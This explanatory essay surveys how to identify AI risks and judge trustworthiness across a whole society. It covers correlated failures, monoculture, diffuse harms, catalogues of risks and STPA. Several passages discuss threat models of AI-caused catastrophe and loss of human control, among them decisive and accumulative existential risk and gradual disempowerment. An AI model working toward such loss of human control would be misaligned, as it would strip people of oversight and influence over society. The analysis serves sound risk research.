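# Identifying AI Risks and Assessing Trustworthiness Across a Whole Society

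## From judging one AI system to judging AI across a society

Most assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) are *single-system assessments*, which examine one model or product. For example, a developer tests a new model before releasing it, or a hospital checks a diagnostic tool before relying on it. But some harms do not come from any single product. Suppose that many people come to rely on chatbots for company and see less of one another as a result. The chatbots come from many companies, each chatbot may have passed its own tests, and part of the loss falls on friends and relatives who never used one. Finding such a harm requires an assessment at the *societal level*, which covers all the AI in use in a society and the people and institutions it affects.

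There is no settled way to judge AI across a whole society. In *Risk Society and AI*, a position paper for a 2025 workshop on AI governance, Følstad and Brandtzaeg observed that AI risk may concern "the totality of AI" from many vendors, while work on trustworthy AI typically deals with single systems. They concluded that researchers still do not understand how to identify AI risks systematically, or how to assess trustworthiness, for a society as a whole. Their paper is a short argument without data and does not provide a method, but they suggest a sociological theory from the 1980s as a starting point for thinking about one.

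### Risk, exposure and trust

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user says. It becomes a *risk*, a possibility of harm with some likelihood and severity, only when it reaches people who are vulnerable to it. *Exposure* is how many people or decisions a system reaches, and how often.

Much of the difference between testing an AI product and judging AI across a society comes from the number of people exposed. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot behaviour seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month. Even a flawless month-long trial with 500 volunteers would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a case. Among 500 million users, the same rate would mean 5,000 cases a month.

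*Risk identification* means finding out which harms could occur and how. *Risk assessment* comes next, because assessors can only evaluate harms that someone has identified. They estimate how likely and how severe those harms are and compare them with what is acceptable.

*Trust* is people's confidence in a system or their reliance on it. *Trustworthiness* means that evidence shows the system deserves trust. People can misjudge which systems deserve trust, so even a well-run poll about AI measures only trust.

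### Official frameworks and the single system

Official guidance holds that an AI system will deserve trust if its risks are managed. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines that describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibilities, works out where its system will operate and what could go wrong there, measures the risks, and acts on them. Article 9 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires a risk management system for any AI system that the Act classes as high-risk.

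All three apply mainly to individual systems with an identifiable organisation behind them. This is sensible because a provider can test and change its own product, and a regulator knows whom to contact. But a hundred providers could each satisfy Article 9 without anyone having assessed the combined effects of their products. (The Act has separate rules on systemic risk.) The 2019 guidelines come nearest to the societal level, because they include societal and environmental well-being as a requirement. Følstad and Brandtzaeg want that requirement extended across systems and providers.

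Even for a single product, the procedure can miss a lot. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) talked for about five hours with five people who deal with AI risk at work. One of them, a cyber-security expert, described a car braking system with between 18 and 23 sensors, all augmented by machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off on the system believed the vehicle had no machine learning. Five people are too few to show how common this is. Still, a risk framework works only if somebody knows what is in the product, and nobody has a list of all the AI components in use across a society.

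### Beck's risk society

Følstad and Brandtzaeg draw on the theory of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose *Risk Society* appeared in 1986. Beck wrote about the dangers that industry creates through its own success. In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture, he called these dangers "manufactured uncertainties", meaning unintended side effects of technological and economic development that result from human decisions and that people often cannot perceive with their senses.

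*Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) gives the example of CFCs, a group of coolant gases. They were discovered about 45 years before the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed, in 1974, that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. The gas worked as intended in every refrigerator, and even a thorough inspection of one would not have revealed the problem, because it came from all of them combined.

Risks of this kind cross borders and can stay hidden for decades. They also involve so many parties that nobody can assign blame with confidence. Beck's usual example is financial crises. In his 2009 article *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he calls the result "organized irresponsibility", in which business, science and government share responsibility but none of them answers for the whole.

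People then misjudge such risks in both directions. Denial lets a danger grow, as Beck thought it had with climate change. Fear of the unknown can do as much harm. Beck's example was the Iraq War, which he saw as at least partly an attempt to prevent something nobody could know about. When the facts are this uncertain, a lot depends on who decides what counts as a risk, and Beck wrote that "risk definition, essentially, is a power game."

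The theory of risk society was not about AI, as Følstad and Brandtzaeg acknowledge, so it is unclear how much of it carries over. Beck's cases were nuclear energy, industrial pollution, genetic engineering and climate change. In a later interview, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, Beck counted "digital freedom risk" among the most important risks that modern societies face. But that concern was about the monitoring of communications and has little to do with machines that hold conversations.

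The idea of side effects fits AI well. Wide uptake can do harm without any attacker, and AI services cross borders as easily as CFCs did. Many products run on a model that some other company built, so a bad outcome may lead back to the model's maker, the product's maker and the user all at once. Prediction has been poor too. Følstad and Brandtzaeg cite the upheaval that language models caused in schools and universities, and also the bold forecasts about jobs that followed the launch of ChatGPT and that had softened by 2024. (AI has changed so much since 2024 that the softening may turn out to be the error.)

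Other parts of the theory apply to AI only by analogy. AI risks sometimes have an identifiable culprit, and Følstad and Brandtzaeg themselves say that substantial risk comes from well-defined companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Beck's gravest cases are beyond repair or compensation, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses a loan on an algorithm's advice can reverse the decision. Fraud with cloned voices is intentional rather than a side effect, and Beck put intentional catastrophes, above all terrorism, in a separate category. Saponaro (2026), in *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor*, examines generative AI through Beck's theory and identifies its simulation of a human-like social actor. This has no counterpart among Beck's examples, since people can become attached to such a simulation but not to a coolant.

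Beck denied that risk reduces to probability multiplied by harm, and described the consequences of global risks as incalculable in principle. Taken literally, that would make assessing risk across a society pointless. But Beck allowed that science can know the new risks "to a degree", though never fully. This weaker reading seems more useful for AI. It is a reason to distrust any single number and to keep looking for harms nobody has listed. It includes no procedure for finding them, and Følstad and Brandtzaeg propose only that researchers pool their work in an open research commons.

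### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, offers something closer to a procedure. It sorts evaluations by what the evaluator examines. It draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that arose because the older practice of checking components one by one and summing the results fails where software and people interact freely.

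Their running example is misinformation. At the *capability* layer, evaluators test how often the AI system itself gets facts wrong. The *human interaction* layer adds the people who use it. Whether they believe the errors depends on who they are, what they want from the system and how clearly the product labels its output. The *systemic impact* layer adds the society, economy or natural environment around the system. Here evaluators ask whether public knowledge or trust in shared media suffers, which depends partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and each later layer adds context that the one before it lacks.

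Emotional dependence on chatbots can be studied at the same three layers. A tester can score a model on how it responds when a lonely user says goodnight. To find out whether users become more isolated, researchers have to follow them for weeks or months, because some effects, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, may appear only after frequent exposure. Whether friendship is declining across a country is a question for the third layer, and testing the model can't answer it.

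To see which layers evaluators cover, the same group collected every evaluation of social and ethical risk that had been applied to a generative AI system and that its members and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6 per cent of these evaluations covered capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. Few evaluations also covered harms to human autonomy, such as a chatbot winning a person's trust and then nudging them into unsafe behaviour.

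These shares cover only what one group of people knew about, and the group did not assume its collection was complete. AI researchers probably know of more benchmarks than labour-market studies, so 5.3 per cent may be too low. The figure is also three years old. But only a very large omission would reverse the order of the shares.

A later and larger survey does not update it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and the environment. Outside evaluators did broader and more rigorous work on bias and harmful content. The survey excluded effects on people and society because they depend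 on how organisations deploy a model. That is a fair choice for a study of models, but it means the survey does not show how often anyone evaluates AI's impact on society.

The third layer poses a further difficulty, because Weidinger and colleagues define it as the impact of *an* AI system on the broader systems around it. A perfect study of one chatbot at that layer could still leave out all the other chatbots and the people who move between them. The group does mention effects that arise across products, such as creative work growing more alike when everyone draws on similar algorithms. But their definition still starts from one system, while Følstad and Brandtzaeg ask about all of them together.

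It is also unclear who should do the evaluations. Weidinger and Isaac give developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities and third parties the main responsibility for assessing systemic impact. This division makes sense in terms of expertise, since a model developer doesn't have a labour-market institute's knowledge of employment. But the proposal comes from a developer, and it assigns systemic impact, the layer with the fewest evaluations, to third parties who see little of what users do with the products.

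### How researchers measure trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is hard to measure even for one system. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2025 at AIES and FAccT, two academic conferences on AI ethics. It found 241 papers with the word "trustworthiness" in the text, and only 43 that met the review's criteria for contributing to an understanding of it.

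Some of those 43 papers used questionnaires in which people rate how far they trust a system. Others measured reliance, for instance by counting how often a participant's answer agreed with the AI's. A third group used technical scores such as precision, the share of a system's positive findings that are correct. Ratings and reliance capture what users perceive and do, and Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the field for conflating trust with trustworthiness. This can mislead badly when users are emotionally dependent on a system. Someone who cannot get through a day without a chatbot would count in its favour on a reliance measure.

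Few papers checked their measures. The reviewers found no explicit verification or validation (confirmation under real conditions of use) in 34 of the 43 papers, and five of the other nine relied on surveys. The papers also covered some qualities much more than others, with transparency coming up in 21 and safety in 3. The sample is narrow, since it covers two conferences and one keyword and excludes papers that call for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it. However, one would expect these conferences to give due attention to the social side of the subject. Mehrotra and colleagues also doubt that companies will fill the gap, since a seller has little reason to publish information that would lower customers' trust to the level the product deserves.

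So there is no agreed score for one system that anyone could add up over all of them, and it is doubtful that adding would be the right operation anyway. Research on AI's effects on society is growing, but in 2026 it still gets far too little emphasis for a problem of this size. The effects are diffuse and often slow, and it is hard to tell what would have happened without AI. What evidence there is comes from quite different kinds of work:

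- catalogues of harms, hazard analysis and foresight exercises, which look for risks in advance
- expert estimates and quantitative risk models
- controlled experiments with people, and with groups of AI systems
- usage records from AI systems already in service
- incident reports, complaints and public posts
- population statistics and opinion surveys
- companies' own risk assessments and disclosures

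## Why assessments of single systems miss effects on society

For some harms, assessing each system separately and adding up the results works perfectly well. Suppose that two translation apps occasionally garble a restaurant menu. One app has 10 million uses a month and wastes an average of two seconds per use. The other has 5 million uses and wastes four seconds. Together they waste 40 million seconds a month, or about 11,000 hours. In general, the total harm is

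H = Σ nᵢhᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of uses of system i (its exposure) and hᵢ is the average harm per use. Each provider can measure its own hᵢ, and anyone with the usage figures can do the rest.

Adding up the harms from each app works for menus because the harms are independent and additive. One app's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and losing four seconds is twice as bad as losing two. Only the diner loses anything, and restaurants don't change their cooking to suit the apps. Many of the harms people fear from AI violate at least one of these conditions.

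### Systems that make the same mistakes

Suppose that 1,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and that each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If the tools err independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, which averages about 0.3 people in 1,000. If the tools make identical errors, perhaps because one vendor supplied them all, all five reject the same 200 people. The table shows how many applicants would be expected to receive each number of wrongful rejections in these two cases, and in a middle case where three employers share a tool.

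| Wrongful rejections per applicant | Five independent tools | Three employers share a tool | All five share a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 512 | 800 |
| 1 | 410 | 256 | 0 |
| 2 | 205 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 | 51 | 128 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 8 | 200 |

Every column contains 1,000 wrongful rejections in total, and every tool gets the same score in its own test. Correlation can still increase the expected total harm, because someone rejected by all five tools has no other chances, while someone rejected by one has four. It would make no difference to that total if five rejections did exactly five times the harm of one.

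AI systems from different vendors can also have correlated failures. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish cases where one model underlies hundreds of products from cases where separate models fail together because their makers used similar data or designs. Only evidence from real hiring tools can show which column they come closest to, and experiments have begun to measure how much real models' errors overlap.

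Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared hiring tool can leave employers worse off even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under fairly mild conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if both kept their human evaluators.

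This happens because a second opinion has value only if it is independent. When both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second must take a name from further down the same list. Its own evaluator would have given it a new ranking, and the top candidate on that ranking might well still have been available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. Under their conditions, the committee does better if it meets again the next day and ranks the remaining candidates afresh than if it takes the second name on its original list.

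Each firm still buys the algorithm, because it gains more when it chooses first than it loses when it chooses second. No firm considers the harm to its rival, which more often finds that the best candidate has already been hired. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The harm from firms sharing a hiring algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates, the expected value of the hires fell by about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sufficiently accurate algorithm improves hiring even when every firm uses it, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

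Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved a limit on this damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When firms choose their advice selfishly, their hires are worth at least half of what the best possible choice of advice would give them, regardless of the number of firms and sources of advice. They call this result "rather reassuring".

This is only partly true. The proof requires, roughly, that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Biased sources weaken the guarantee as they break that condition, and remove it if they break it badly enough. Bias is also one of the main reasons people worry about shared hiring tools. In addition, both papers count only the value of the hires to employers. If the five firms in the table filled their posts with equally good people, neither paper would count the 200 applicants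 whom no firm would interview as a loss.

### Small effects that matter in sum

The additive formula also fails when part of the harm falls on people who never used the system. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) separates three kinds of harm, with the example of a biased facial recognition system. *Individual harm* is the discrimination against a particular person. *Collective harm* is the sum of these harms across the group the system misjudges. *Societal harm* is damage to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its members equally, and it affects even people the system never scanned.

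Collective harm fits the formula because it is by definition a sum of harms to individuals. Societal harm is distinct from those individual harms, as another of Smuha's cases shows more clearly. When officials rely on AI outputs that they cannot check, nobody can properly answer for the legality of the decision. This weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with those officials.

Harm to society usually comes from widespread, repeated use and tends to appear late. The people directly affected rarely report it. They may not know what happened to them, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. The damage to each person may be too small to justify a lawsuit (the threshold problem), or they may have agreed to the practice because they benefited from it (the egocentrism problem). All three seem likely with companion chatbots. For example, a user who enjoys the product has no reason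 to complain, even if friends who never agreed to anything see less of that user.

Small effects can also combine to cross a threshold. A choir with 24 members might need 16 to perform. If three companion chatbots each lead three members to stay at home, only 15 turn up and the choir closes. Someone assessing one chatbot alone would find that three people go out a little less and that the choir could carry on with the other 21. The 15 members who still came bear most of the loss.

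The choir also helps explain a common objection to assessing diffuse harms, that nobody can attribute them. With three chatbots, removing any one of them would save the choir, so each maker looks fully responsible. If a fourth chatbot kept another three members at home, removing any one of the four would leave 15 members and the choir would still close, so each maker could truthfully say that its product made no difference.

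This is a serious problem for a court that has to decide which company should pay, but less so for someone who wants to know whether AI made the difference, because all 24 members would have come if there had been no chatbots. Scientists similarly attributed ozone loss to CFCs without tracing it to any particular refrigerator. In practice, though, real choirs also lose members to television, long working hours and house moves, and there is seldom a similar town without chatbots to compare them with. Estimates of AI's share will therefore be uncertain, sometimes hopelessly so, even where AI did have an effect.

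In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh considers the most extreme outcome of accumulation. She contrasts two ways AI could lead to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity could not recover. On the *decisive* route, one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, is enough. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger makes it collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up to a significant total.

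In her illustration, set in 2040, AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecure household devices and unemployment have already weakened institutions and people's trust in them. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. The same attack would presumably have been a terrible but temporary emergency for a society in better condition.

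This thought experiment gives no probabilities, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity ending, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic only partly supports her reply, because it spread worldwide within months but did not cause a collapse. Her argument does establish the more modest but useful point that risks which each look tolerable may not be tolerable in combination.

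The decisive route, on the other hand, includes some of the best cases for testing one system at a time. Suppose that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Almost none of its uses would do any harm, but its term nᵢhᵢ could still outweigh all the others combined. Testers can look for that ability before release, and the developer can hold the model back. Population statistics would not help here, since they would record the harm only after it happened. A test of one model cannot show whether another developer's model offers the same help, so every sufficiently capable model needs the test. Kasirzadeh recommends both central oversight of the most advanced development and a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data on how disruptions build up.

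### Safe parts that combine unsafely

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the lessons of system safety engineering to AI. The AUC in the title is a common measure of a model's accuracy. The paper treats safety as an *emergent* property, which depends on how the parts interact and is hard to describe in terms of the parts alone. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

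Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, nobody told the pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Its good record in the tanker was weak evidence that it would be safe in the airliner. Similarly, a language model's good record at drafting emails is weak evidence that it can safely advise patients.

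Kroll and colleagues also warn against calculating the risk of a disaster by multiplying the failure rates of the components. Suppose a safety system has two backups, each failing once in 1,000 occasions. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million. If both depend on the same power supply, which fails once in 10,000 occasions, they fail together about a hundred times as often. A chatbot company that checks one model's answers with another has the same problem if both models learned the same mistakes.

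When many separately owned systems interact, the combined system may have no designer. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, worked through scenarios for an electricity grid in which AI agents trade energy. The agents may move as a herd and make prices volatile, or settle into tacit collusion, keeping prices high without any agreement. Herding could arise if, for example, a million home batteries all started charging at two in the morning because the forecast said power would be cheap then. Charging at that hour would make sense for each battery alone, but together they would create the kind of peak in demand that the timing was meant to avoid. Darius and colleagues built their scenarios from existing research rather than from observations of a working grid, so the scenarios show what could go wrong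 but not how often. Experiments with groups of agents can test some of the same patterns.

The harm a system does also depends on the people and services around it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, uses Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people, as an example. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice reduces one hazard, but how much it helps a desperate user also depends on whether that person has someone else to call for help.

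The essay concludes that organisations deploying AI should assess their own uses of it and not systemic risks. This is reasonable, since a hospital has no means of assessing AI's effect on a country. But someone other than the deployer still has to assess systemic risks. The essay recommends that policymakers start from a harm, map all the technical and organisational parts that contribute to it, and bring in outside experts.

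Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, especially from hypothetical future inventions, because they think such questions distract from risks in real settings. That seems too strong for a case like the pathogen, where the risk depends on what the model can explain as well as who has access to a laboratory.

### When people and institutions adapt

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the rest of the world stays the same when AI is introduced. In practice, competitors, employers and governments respond, and their responses change both nᵢ and hᵢ. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out these effects. They add a *structural* perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

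Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the First World War. On one prominent account, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made a wider war more likely. Historians still dispute how much this mattered. If the account is right, the railways did harm while working as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in AI that makes it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles. A government that fears losing its missiles might strike first in a crisis, perhaps without using any AI in the attack.

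Incentives can also cause what looks like a technical accident. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but a test of that system alone would have missed the cause.

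The Uber crash was still an accident, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defining "structural risk" as risk in which structural causes are especially important leaves its boundaries vague. The idea is more useful for asking, about any risk, whether the danger would remain if one company or engineer behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what triggered it.

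*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose their influence over society through adaptation, without any AI system seizing power. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because economies and governments need their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

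Suppose that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Firms that keep humans in charge then lose out to firms that don't. Wages fall as a share of income, and consumers' influence falls with them. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages needs its citizens' cooperation less. It could redistribute the profits, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them.

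Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a drift could occur even if every AI system did what its designers specified. In that case, a test of any one system would find nothing wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream of the model, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

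The early stages may not require fully autonomous AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output drifts from what people on their own would have valued, important work could become worse by human standards even though humans nominally did it.

The full scenario requires permanent disempowerment, which is a demanding condition. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh model only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies in their models slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in history new technologies have met with conflict,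 and people have changed course.

The criticism is fair, especially of Kasirzadeh's scenario. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would weaken the resistance. The disagreement is therefore over whether the resistance would be stronger than the pressure, and nobody has measured either. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central feedback loop mathematically. Such a model can show what follows from assumed strengths, but researchers still need to measure the actual ones.

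A more practical objection is that public agencies already watch the outcomes. Statistical offices count jobs, central banks monitor financial stability and health agencies track mental illness. If AI caused mass unemployment, employment figures would show it even if nobody had assessed AI. This is mostly right for large, sudden harms, and duplicating the agencies' work would be wasteful.

This argument is less convincing for slow or slight harms. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that the losses from a shared algorithm could persist at a low level without any shock to draw attention to them. A health agency that sees loneliness rise cannot tell how much of the rise comes from chatbots unless it also knows who uses them and how. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the biggest practical obstacle within a country is that regulators lack resources and competence, and across borders there is no overall authority.

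Financial supervision had a similar gap. After the 2008 crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch the financial system as a whole, alongside the supervisors of individual banks. Hacker and colleagues think the EU applied too little of this experience in its AI Act, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while decades of research on finance have focused on interactions.

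Smuha models her approach on environmental law, which lets members of the public demand information or challenge certain decisions without proving that they were personally harmed. The European Environment Agency gathers and publishes independent data on the state of the environment. She proposes that a public body do the same for AI's effects on society, but concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill.

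Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking quantities such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI have become. They acknowledge that even with those figures, there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a state serves the people in it.

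## Finding risks in advance: catalogues, hazard analysis and foresight

A health agency that already measures how often people see their friends will compare those figures with chatbot use only if somebody has suggested that chatbots might affect friendship. To find possible effects like this, researchers have tried collecting harms described in others' publications, examining a system's parts and controls to see what could go wrong, and imagining what would follow if a technology spread.

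### Catalogues of published risks

The AI Risk Repository, a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, which returned 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software to predict when further screening would no longer be worthwhile, and kept 43. They added another 31 that experts later recommended.

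The team copied each risk in its original words as far as possible and classified the entries in two ways. The first classification is by cause, recording whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The second has 24 kinds of hazard and harm in seven domains. Emotional dependence on chatbots belongs under "overreliance and unsafe use", which explicitly includes weaker social ties.

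According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700 by December 2025, the latest update that the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists. This growth mostly reflects how much people have written about AI risks. Two documents that both warn about leaks of private data add two entries, so 1,725 is not the number of different ways AI can do harm.

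The Repository is most useful as a checklist. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 categories and the broadest covers 20, so a company that relies on any one document will probably overlook something. Only 7 per cent of the documents include risks that arise when AI systems, such as the energy-trading agents in the previous section, interact with one another.

The catalogue is less suited to assessing risks at the societal level. The team found "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad to classify by cause, although a societal assessment should look for exactly that kind of harm. The search also excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a specialist study of emotional dependence would not have qualified. The entries don't include how likely or severe each risk is, or how one risk affects another.

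*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) focuses on large-scale harms and uses the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Three researchers screened 1,452 unique documents from three databases. A rapid review of the 86 that remained produced 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. The categories include loss of control, damage to democracy, and irreversible change to social structures and human relationships. The sources include dependence on a few dominant models and the difficulty of noticing slow or subtle harm.

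Uuk and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any of these risks was plausible. They searched for phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm", so their taxonomy shows only what academics who used such phrases were discussing in 2024.

Both catalogues can contain only what somebody has already published. A similar catalogue of refrigeration hazards compiled in 1973 would have listed poisonous and flammable coolants, and CFCs would have looked like the solution. It would have omitted damage to the ozone layer, because Rowland and Molina did not publish their warning until 1974.

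### Tracing harm from one AI system

Hazard analysis can find harms that are not yet in the literature, because the analyst starts from how a system works. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) borrows a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Engineers who assess a nuclear power plant trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core, and use the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves to calculate how likely each sequence is. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so the paper divides an AI system into *aspects* instead.

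There are four kinds of aspect. *Capabilities* are what the system can do, and *domain knowledge* is what it knows about subjects such as psychology or biology. *Affordances* are the tools, settings and surroundings that let it act. *Impact domains* are where harm occurs, whether in individuals, society or the natural world.

The assessors take one aspect of the system at a time, suppose that it reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harms that could arise when the system does something well as well as when it does it badly. For example, a hypothetical companion chatbot with a poor memory may hurt its user by forgetting a bereavement, while one that remembers every conversation for ten years may be harder to give up than most friends.

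Next, the assessors trace *pathways* between the system and the harm, working in both directions. Working forward from the chatbot's memory, they might find that a user confides in it more, tells friends less, and hears from them less in return. Working backward, they might start with a rise in the number of people who have nobody to call in an emergency, and ask how AI could have caused it. This could reveal a different pathway, such as neighbours who stop checking on an elderly man because they assume his chatbot would notice if something were wrong. That would be a spillover, since it could happen even if the neighbours had never used a chatbot.

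Finally, the assessors assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band. The bands are wide, often a factor of ten, because there is rarely enough data for a precise figure. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Uncertainty can grow with each step in a pathway. If the probability of each of three steps is known only to within a factor of ten, the probability of the whole sequence is known only to within a factor of a thousand. A separate problem is how well experts can estimate such probabilities at all.

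Wisakanto and colleagues say it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. They choose breadth over precision and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems the right choice for finding risks. But the assessment still begins with one AI system and treats every other company's chatbot as part of its surroundings. An assessor could treat all companion chatbots as one system, but would then need test results and design details from every company that makes them.

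### Tracing failures of control

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, adapts more easily to many products at once. It comes from the same system safety tradition as the work of Kroll and colleagues. The analyst starts with the losses people want to prevent, then asks who could prevent them and how. An invented example about companion chatbots shows the four steps.

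**Defining losses and hazards.** Suppose the loss is that people lose friendships they would have wanted to keep. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss. Here, the hazard is a society in which many people spend so much time with chatbots that they neglect their friends.

The analyst draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who can influence whom and what information comes back. A regulator makes rules for companies, companies design the chatbots, and the chatbots respond to users. Usage data go back to the companies, which report to the regulator. Friends can influence a user too, but they have no channel to the companies or the regulator.

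In STPA, analysts look for **unsafe control actions** by checking four standard ways in which an action, or its absence, can be unsafe. Suppose the regulator can limit daily chatbot use.

| How control could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | Heavy use spreads and there is no limit |
| The action itself does harm | A sudden limit cuts off people who have nobody else to talk to |
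| The timing or order is wrong | The limit arrives after the friendships have ended |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The regulator lifts the limit after one quiet year and heavy use returns |

**Analysts work out how each could come about.** The regulator might fail to set a limit that people need because company reports don't show each person's total use. For example, every company might have to report how many of its users spend more than two hours a day with its chatbot. Someone who spends 90 minutes a day with each of three chatbots spends four and a half hours in total but appears in none of the reports. Even if every report is accurate and every chatbot works as its designers intended, the regulator could see low numbers and reasonably do nothing.

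The analysis found that total use per person is not being measured, and that surveying people as well as companies would fix this. Testing the three chatbots separately would not have revealed the problem. But the analyst had to name lost friendship as a loss at the start, and STPA would not have helped anyone who had not thought of it. STPA also works best where somebody is in charge. No one has overall authority over many of AI's effects on society, and although the diagram will show this, there are then fewer control actions to examine. STPA does not produce probabilities either, so it cannot be used to decide which of the four rows deserves attention first.

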